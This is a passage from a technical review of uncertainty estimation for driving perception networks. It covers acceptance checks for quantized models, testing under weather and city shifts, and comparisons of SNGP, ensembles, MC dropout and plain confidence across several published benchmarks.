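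*Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) gives each ensemble member its own normalization layers and shares all other weights. These layers hold about 1% of the parameters, so the memory for weights barely grows. To get all predictions from one pass, the method repeats the input once per member and processes the copies as a batch.

The single pass still does the arithmetic of several passes. Ahmed and colleagues give its latency as that of one network, but they report only relative figures, not measurements on a device. On a microcontroller without parallel units, five members would take about five times as long as one. Compilers also usually merge batch normalization into the preceding convolution, which here would create separate convolution weights for each member and lose the memory saving.

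On CamVid, five members segmented road scenes about as accurately as one network. On each of ten small regression datasets, the predicted distributions fitted the test data worse than a deep ensemble's.

### Comparing the device with the reference model

Average accuracy can fail to show that the uncertainty estimate has degraded. Suppose the reference model and the device each flag 50 of 1,000 boxes as uncertain, but only 35 of those boxes are the same. The totals match, but 30 boxes are now treated differently. An acceptance check therefore has to compare the two versions image by image.

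In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) compared the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of networks that classify breast tumors in mammograms as malignant or benign. They measured how similar the two versions' probabilities were for each image. When the similarity was below 0.8, the 8-bit ResNet-50 was right for 30% of images, compared with 71% for the rest.

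Part of this difference arises because there are only two classes, so one version must be right whenever the two disagree. The 32-bit network was right on about 70% of the low-similarity images. The comparison finds decisions that quantization changed, which is what an acceptance check needs, but it cannot find mistakes that both versions share. It needs no labels, so a carmaker can run it on large amounts of unannotated video.

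For a detector, the check could work as follows:

1. Select recordings of clear days, night, fog and unusual objects. Leave out the images used for range setting and refitting.
2. Save the reference model's features, logits, boxes and uncertainties at 32-bit precision.
3. Feed the device exactly the same prepared images, first with a 32-bit build, then half precision, then 8-bit. The first build that differs noticeably shows which conversion caused the problem. Repeat the test with raw camera frames to catch differences in resizing or color conversion.
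4. Look for infinite values, negative variances and variances of exactly zero.
5. Match the boxes from both versions by class and overlap. Count unmatched boxes separately, since a pedestrian whose box has disappeared has no uncertainty to compare.
6. For matched boxes, calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of uncertainties and the largest differences. Do this separately for each condition, because a good result on clear days can hide a poor one in fog.
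7. Apply the refitted thresholds and count how many boxes and frames would be treated differently.

The team should set the limits before running the check, based on how the car uses the uncertainty estimate. If the average uncertainty is 0.10 on clear days and 0.16 in fog, a typical conversion error of 0.05 is nearly as large as the difference between the two conditions. An error of 0.005 would probably be acceptable, as long as few decisions change.

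When a check fails, the cause is often a small part of the network. The engineer can return one layer at a time to 16 or 32 bits and keep the change that restores the most agreement for the least added time. A new compiler version may use different routines for the same network, so the engineer needs to repeat the check after each rebuild.

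## Testing what is lost under distribution shift

Comparing a compiled network with its reference model cannot uncover a fault that both share. If the uncertainty estimate stops tracking the errors in fog, their outputs will still match. Finding such a fault takes labeled images from conditions missing from the training data, and simpler uncertainty estimates to compare against.

### Three sources of test images

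Graded corruptions are the easiest to obtain. The engineer adds artificial noise, blur, fog or snow to ordinary test images at several strengths. The labels stay valid, and because the scenes stay the same, any change in the results comes from the corruption. Cityscapes-C applies 15 corruptions at five severities to the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, which gives 37,500 test images. A device running at 30 frames a second can process them in 21 minutes.

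Artificial fog is a rough copy of real fog. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) cites earlier work on image classifiers that found little or no correlation between robustness to artificial shifts and robustness to natural ones. A test therefore also needs recordings of real weather at different times of day. Grouping these by a measured quantity, such as visibility or the height of the sun, helps because a label like "night" covers both a lit shopping street and an unlit road. Driving the same route in each condition keeps differences in traffic and buildings out of the comparison.

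A new city changes the road markings, vehicles and buildings, and often the camera too. The first test should use clear daylight, so that weather does not affect the results. Public datasets make this difficult. Cityscapes was recorded in German cities, mostly by day in good weather, so moving from it to BDD100K changes the country, the weather and the light at once.

### Running the test

1. Use the compiled network at the precision the car will use, because quantization can change the uncertainty estimate.
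2. Fit the temperature, variance scales and thresholds on ordinary held-out images, then leave them alone. Fitting them on the shifted images would use information that the car will not have.
3. Run the new method and the plain network's own softmax or sigmoid score on the same images. Include the plain score both with and without temperature scaling.
4. Run an ensemble of five plain networks offline. It has no deadline to meet, and it indicates how much improvement is realistic.
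5. For every corruption, severity and weather condition, record the accuracy, the ECE, the error-ranking AUROC and the coverage at the allowed risk.
6. For a detector, count missed objects separately, and compare position errors only on objects that all the methods found.
7. Repeat everything with networks trained from at least three random seeds, and preferably five.

Temperature scaling is a fairer baseline than the raw score because it adds almost no computation. In the 3D detection tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, it also lowered the calibration error on corrupted images, so Gillis and Trappenberg's claim that such corrections improve calibration only on familiar data is too strong as a general rule. Temperature scaling also provides a check on the evaluation code. In a detector with a sigmoid for each class, a single temperature cannot change the order of the scores, so the error-ranking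 AUROC must stay exactly the same.

### Why each severity needs its own result

Combining all severities into one AUROC can make a useless uncertainty estimate look good. Suppose 5% of predictions are wrong on clear images and 40% in heavy fog, with equal numbers of predictions from each. A fog sensor assigns an uncertainty of 0 to every clear-image prediction and 1 to every fog prediction. Within each condition, all predictions get the same uncertainty, so the AUROC is 0.5. Over the combined set it is 0.75, because most of the wrong predictions come from fog and most of the right ones come from clear images.

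The combined figure is relevant if one threshold has to work in all weather, but for a car already in fog, the relevant figure is the one for fog alone.

Training seeds matter because the differences between methods are often small. Suppose each method's AUROC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. With five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.006. A gain of 0.02 is then probably real, while a gain of 0.005 could easily be chance.

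Repeating an experiment with ensembles takes a lot of computation, since five independent ensembles of five networks each means training 25 networks. A team can instead train ten networks and draw several groups of five from them, but these groups share members, so their results will vary less than those of independent ensembles.

### The 2022 benchmark of single-pass methods

Postels and colleagues carried out much of this procedure for single-pass methods in their 2022 benchmark. They used graded corruptions and simulated changes in daylight and rain, but did not test on data from a new city, apply temperature scaling or use compiled networks.

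They tested SNGP, DDU, DUQ, MIR, DCU and PostNet. DCU first trains the backbone to recognize altered copies of the same image among many others, which forces it to keep details of each image, and then fits Gaussians to the features. PostNet learns a normalizing flow for each class during training and uses the resulting densities as evidence for a Dirichlet distribution. They compared these methods with MC dropout, a deep ensemble (ten members in the classification tests) and the softmax entropy of a plain network.

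The classification tests used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which have the same 15 corruptions and five severities as Cityscapes-C. The segmentation tests used one set of networks trained on Cityscapes and another trained on images from CARLA, a driving simulator.

In a simulator, researchers can change one condition while the rest stay fixed. The CARLA training data come from four towns, each with 32 sequences of 500 frames recorded under a midday sun. For the test images, the cars follow the same paths among the same objects while the sun moves from 90° above the horizon to 5° below it. It moves in 5° steps until it reaches 15°, then in 1° steps because the scene changes quickly around sunset. A separate series increases the rain in four steps. Of the 36 sun positions, 21 are at 15° or lower, so if each position contributes the same number of images, the combined result mostly reflects dusk.

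### The lift-curve metric

Besides the error-ranking AUROC, Postels and colleagues introduced a metric based on the lift curve. It orders all $N$ predictions from least to most uncertain and calculates the accuracy $F(k)$ of the first $k$ for every $k$. It then compares these accuracies with the overall accuracy $F(N)$, which is what a random order would give on average:

$$\text{AULC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{F(k)}{F(N)}-1$$

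Dividing this by the value for a perfect order gives the relative score, rAULC. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The division is meant to keep more accurate networks from having an advantage.

The lift-curve score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the AUROC does. Suppose ten predictions are ranked from most to least certain, and three are wrong. If the errors are in fourth, sixth and tenth place, the AUROC is 0.67 and the lift-curve score is 0.49. If they are in first, ninth and tenth place, the AUROC is still 0.67, but the lift-curve score drops to −0.10 because the error in first place lowers the accuracy of every group that starts with the most certain prediction.

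### Results on corrupted images and in the simulator

Each table cell gives the AUROC followed by the lift-curve score, both calculated over all severities, including the unaltered images. The CIFAR datasets and Cityscapes-C use the 15 artificial corruptions. A dash means there is no result.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Cityscapes-C | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.782 / 0.708 | 0.762 / 0.596 | 0.815 / 0.737 | 0.854 / 0.818 |
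| MC dropout | 0.866 / 0.829 | 0.818 / 0.726 | 0.846 / 0.785 | 0.843 / 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 / 0.833 | 0.824 / 0.713 | 0.835 / 0.751 | 0.863 / 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 / 0.766 | 0.788 / 0.623 | 0.833 / 0.759 | 0.853 / 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.673 / 0.441 | 0.635 / 0.339 | 0.731 / 0.542 | 0.467 / −0.038 |
| MIR | 0.790 / 0.697 | 0.726 / 0.514 | 0.729 / 0.564 | 0.744 / 0.619 |
| DUQ | 0.773 / 0.614 | – | – | – |
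| DCU | 0.794 / 0.706 | 0.750 / 0.558 | – | – |
| PostNet | 0.784 / 0.676 | 0.743 / 0.603 | – | – |

The dashes for DUQ reflect the training failures described earlier. DCU needed batches too large for segmentation, and PostNet's training was too unstable.

DDU's AUROC of 0.467 on CARLA is below chance, so misclassified pixels tended to have slightly lower uncertainty than correctly classified ones. A more accurate network does not necessarily have a more useful uncertainty estimate. DCU classified 94.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 88.2% for the plain network, but its uncertainty estimates ranked errors only slightly better.

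Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently ranks errors better than softmax, but their CARLA results contradict this. On CARLA, SNGP has an AUROC of 0.853 against 0.854 for softmax, and a lift-curve score of 0.813 against 0.818. These differences are too small to show that SNGP is worse, but they are not an improvement. MC dropout was not consistent either, as it was best on Cityscapes-C but clearly below softmax on CARLA.

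### How much of the ensemble's gain SNGP keeps

SNGP costs much less than an ensemble, so a fair question is how much of the ensemble's improvement it delivers. With $a$ for a method's AUROC, the share is

$$\text{share}=\frac{a_{\text{SNGP}}-a_{\text{softmax}}}{a_{\text{ensemble}}-a_{\text{softmax}}}$$

The first three columns of figures use the AUROC, and the last repeats the calculation with the lift-curve score.

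| | Ensemble's gain | SNGP's gain | Share kept | Share by lift curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.068 | 0.051 | 75% | 46% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.062 | 0.026 | 42% | 23% |
| Cityscapes-C | 0.020 | 0.018 | 90% | 157% |
| CARLA | 0.009 | −0.001 | none | ensemble has no gain |

The 90% on Cityscapes-C is a share of the ensemble's small gain over softmax. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one wrong and one right pixel, softmax gives the wrong pixel the higher uncertainty in 815, SNGP in 833 and the ensemble in 835. Rounding the three AUROCs to three decimals can alone move the share anywhere between 85% and 95%. Variation between training runs could move it much further, and the segmentation results include no measure of that variation. The number of runs is also unclear, since the main text gives five and the appendix three.

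The results differ again in the lift-curve column, where SNGP keeps less than half of the gain on both CIFAR datasets but beats the ensemble on Cityscapes-C. On CARLA, the plain softmax scores highest of all the methods, so there is no gain over it to keep.

The combined CARLA figures may hide a difference at night. In one example, with the sun 5° below the horizon, the networks labeled almost the entire sky as "building". SNGP, MIR and MC dropout assigned more uncertainty to this mistake than the plain network did. One example is weak evidence, but it is a reason to look at the darkest images separately.

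### Choices that may have affected the ranking

The benchmark scores the plain network by entropy but the ensemble and MC dropout by disagreement. Disagreement leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, even though predictions for ambiguous pixels are often wrong. Ranking by the entropy of the averaged prediction might have raised the ensemble's AUROC, which would make SNGP's share smaller.

DDU may have done worse than it should. In a separate test, Postels and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well they recognized photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. Their version of DDU reached an AUROC of 0.663, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 for the same two datasets. The network, the training settings or the reimplementation could explain the difference. This makes the exact DDU figures unreliable, but the conclusion about density methods is also based on MIR,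 which some of Postels's team developed. MIR ranked errors worse than softmax on three of the four datasets.

DUQ was at a different disadvantage because the benchmark chose each method's settings by the loss on ordinary validation images. For DUQ, this selected a gradient penalty of zero, which left it with no protection against feature collapse.

More protection might not have helped. In a test on rotated handwritten digits, stronger protection went with higher lift-curve scores for MIR and SNGP (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.61) but with lower scores for DDU and DUQ (−0.43 and −0.83).

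The segmentation networks were also weak. On ordinary Cityscapes images, their predicted regions overlapped the true ones by only 50% to 53% on average, compared with about 74% for the BiSeNetV1 network that Goan and Fookes ran on a Jetson. A stronger network makes fewer and different mistakes, which may be easier or harder to rank.

SNGP adds much less latency than sampling. On a V100 server GPU, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.36 ms with the plain network, 0.44 ms with SNGP and 5.17 ms with ten MC dropout samples. Training with SNGP took 2.2 times as long per image as ordinary training.

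### Plain confidence in a YOLO detector

In the TU Wien thesis *Increasing trustworthiness of edge AI by adding uncertainty estimation to object detection*, Hofstätter (2025) compared uncertainty methods on the small detector YOLO11n. Hofstätter trained each version on Cityscapes and on KITTI, and tested it on Cityscapes images with added fog or rain, on BDD100K and on nuImages.

The four versions were:

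- the plain detector, with one minus its confidence as the uncertainty;
- an "ensemble" that duplicates parts of the network and compares their outputs;
- MC dropout;
- an evidential head.

Four metrics measured how well the uncertainty separated correct boxes from wrong ones, including the error-ranking AUROC and the minimum uncertainty error. The latter is the average of the share of correct boxes rejected and the share of wrong boxes kept, at the threshold that best separates the two groups.

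According to netidee, the plain detector did best on the uncertainty metrics, the evidential head came close, and the ensemble and MC dropout were clearly worse. All four found objects about equally well. On a server processor without a GPU, the plain detector ran at about 21 frames a second, the evidential head at 19, the ensemble at 16 and MC dropout at less than 7. The uncertainty results appear only as bar charts, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

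netidee's *Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches* (2025), from an earlier round of the same project, suggests that the choice of score mattered as much as the choice of method. It evaluates the plain detector with two scores. One minus the highest class confidence worked well, while the entropy of the class scores did significantly worse, although both came from a detector fine-tuned on the same data. The ensemble and MC dropout also used entropy in that round. If the final evaluation kept those scores, they may have lost because of the entropy.

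Entropy can rank boxes wrongly in a detector that scores each class with its own sigmoid. Suppose a doubtful box scores 0.3 for car and 0.003 each for pedestrian and cyclist, while a clear box scores 0.9, 0.03 and 0.03. Entropy needs scores that add up to one, so the program might first divide each score by the box's total. The doubtful box then has an entropy of 0.16 bits and the clear one 0.40 bits, so the doubtful box looks more certain. One minus the highest score gives 0.7 for the doubtful box and 0.1 for the clear one, which is the right order.

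The result is good evidence for starting with the plain confidence. It is weaker evidence against ensembles, because the members of the tested ensemble share most of their layers. The study did not include SNGP or a density method.

### Single objects in snow, rain and fog

Diet and colleagues avoided the problem of missed boxes by cutting single objects out of driving images. Separate networks predicted the class of each object and the position of its box. The training set contains 25,248 BDD100K cutouts in seven classes. The shifted test sets include real Canadian winter scenes, simulated rain and fog at two strengths, and "corner cases" such as concrete mixers and seated people.

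The table gives classification results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of the three backbones. The results for real snow and rain and for corner cases cover only two classes, vehicles and pedestrians.

| | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, plain | ECE, ensemble | ECE, MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.8% | 96.1% | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Real snow and rain | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
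| Light fog | 91.2% | 91.8% | 0.017 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Heavy fog | 83.0% | 84.2% | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.035 |
| Light rain | 85.0% | 88.1% | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Heavy rain | 72.9% | 77.5% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Corner cases | 89.5% | 91.3% | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.067 |

The plain network's calibration held up better than its accuracy. In heavy rain it lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, but its ECE rose only to 0.032, because its confidence fell almost as much. ECE was highest for the corner cases, where the view is clear but the object is unusual. Poor calibration is more dangerous there than in heavy rain, because nothing about the image indicates that the prediction may be wrong.

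Real snow and rain had little effect, partly because about 15% of the training cutouts already show one or the other. Only 36 cutouts show fog. A team should count how many training images show a condition before treating it as a shift.

Position uncertainty was poorly calibrated even without a shift. On ordinary images, the calibration error for box coordinates was 0.30 for the ensemble and 0.17 for MC dropout. In heavy rain, it was 0.28 for the ensemble and 0.30 for MC dropout. These networks do not predict a variance, so the estimate contains only the spread between ensemble members or dropout samples.

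The placement of the dropout also mattered. A single dropout layer directly after the backbone worked well for class uncertainty, except in corner cases, but its position uncertainty was badly calibrated. Dropout before the last layer worked better for positions. An engineer who samples only part of a detector's head therefore has to test class and position uncertainty separately, and under more than one kind of shift.

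### A network in new cities

Moving to another dataset can harm calibration more than the weather did in those tests. In *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*, Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes and tested it on BDD100K without further training.

| | Pixel accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network on Cityscapes | 95.5% | 1.5% |
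| Plain network on BDD100K | 83.9% | 9.6% |
| Trained with random color changes, on BDD100K | 89.4% | 5.1% |
| Five different networks, average of each alone, on BDD100K | 89.8% | 4.6% |
| The same five as an ensemble, on BDD100K | 91.7% | 1.1% |

Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and hue of the training images nearly halved the calibration error in the new cities. This adds nothing to the running time, so the plain baseline in a shift test should include it. Otherwise, an uncertainty method may appear to solve a problem that better training data would have reduced.

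The ensemble lowered the error much further, but it is stronger than the usual kind. Its members use different backbones and different alterations of the training images, because networks trained from random weights alone did poorly on these datasets. An ensemble of five networks with the same design might reduce the error less.

When ensemble members disagree, their average is less confident than most of them. This helps if the members are overconfident, but it can overcorrect if they are already well calibrated. In another experiment, the networks were trained on images from a video game. On images from that game, the single networks had an average ECE of 0.2%, while the ensemble had an ECE of 1.0%.

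### Why the comparisons disagree

Gillis and Trappenberg write in their July 2026 review that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and OOD detection. In their comparison table, however, they rate SNGP between medium and high on both and ensembles high, relying mainly on a paper by SNGP's developers. Given these ratings, their statement is best read as a claim that SNGP comes close to a deep ensemble.

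The claim is still consistent with the 2022 benchmark because the two concern different measurements. Liu and colleagues measured calibration on corrupted classification images, where SNGP came close to an ensemble. Postels and colleagues measured error ranking, where SNGP kept between 0% and 90% of the ensemble's gain. Their networks also did better at OOD detection than at ranking. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.861 and MIR reached 0.840, compared with 0.758 for the ensemble. A company that needs a warning about unfamiliar scenes and one that needs to discard doubtful boxes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same networks.

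How much other methods can improve on the plain score depends on the task. A detector is trained to give objects higher confidence than background, which is close to what the YOLO11 comparison measured. In segmentation, softmax confidence is already low along object edges, where many ordinary mistakes occur. This may be why the plain network had an AUROC above 0.8 on both driving datasets and the alternatives added so little.

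How well a single network compares with an ensemble also depends on the type of shift. Hofman and colleagues found a single network highly competitive for deciding which predictions to withhold, but they tested this on ordinary ImageNet images, so the finding does not cover fog or a new city. The ensemble was clearly better in their OOD test, which used photographs of textures and of plants and animals. Weather falls between these two cases, since the objects are still cars and pedestrians but look different.

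Results from studies of individual methods vary similarly. CertainNet detected more cars on unfamiliar roads than the ensemble it was compared with, and a distilled student outperformed its MC dropout teacher in new cities. However, the ensemble of decoders stayed better calibrated than GroupEnsemble in synthetic fog. Each result depends on how well the ensemble or teacher was built, which is another reason to test all the methods on one detector.

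The driving results suggest that ensembles improve calibration under shift more than they improve error ranking. In segmentation, the ensemble cut calibration error in new cities by three-quarters, whereas the AUROC gains in the 2022 benchmark were 0.02 or less. These figures come from different networks and ensembles, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds, measuring only error ranking would underestimate what a car loses by running one network instead of five.

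### What these studies leave unmeasured

None of these comparisons measures the ECE of SNGP on driving images under shift. The 2022 benchmark covers only ranking, so it does not show whether SNGP keeps the ensemble's advantage in calibration under shift, which seems to be the ensemble's largest. The benchmark also omits a plain network with temperature scaling, which might close some of the calibration gap without extra computation at inference.

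For detection, the YOLO11 study covers evidential heads and MC dropout but neither SNGP nor a full ensemble. Diet and colleagues use cutouts, which leave out the search for objects. Neither study tests whether uncertainty rises in a region where the detector has missed someone. To test this, one would need a score for each region of the image and labels for the missed objects, and then measure how often a missed pedestrian lies in a region with a warning.

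Postels and colleagues ran their networks on a server GPU rather than embedded hardware, as the YOLO11 study did for its main timings, and neither reports how an 8-bit version behaves as fog thickens. Clipping of unusual features could make the loss from quantization grow with the severity of the shift, and good agreement between the 8-bit and full-precision versions on clear images would not rule that out.

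A team can fill much of this gap for its own detector by training five plain networks and five with the candidate method. The plain networks provide the confidence baseline and its spread across the five seeds, and the team can also run them together offline as the ensemble.
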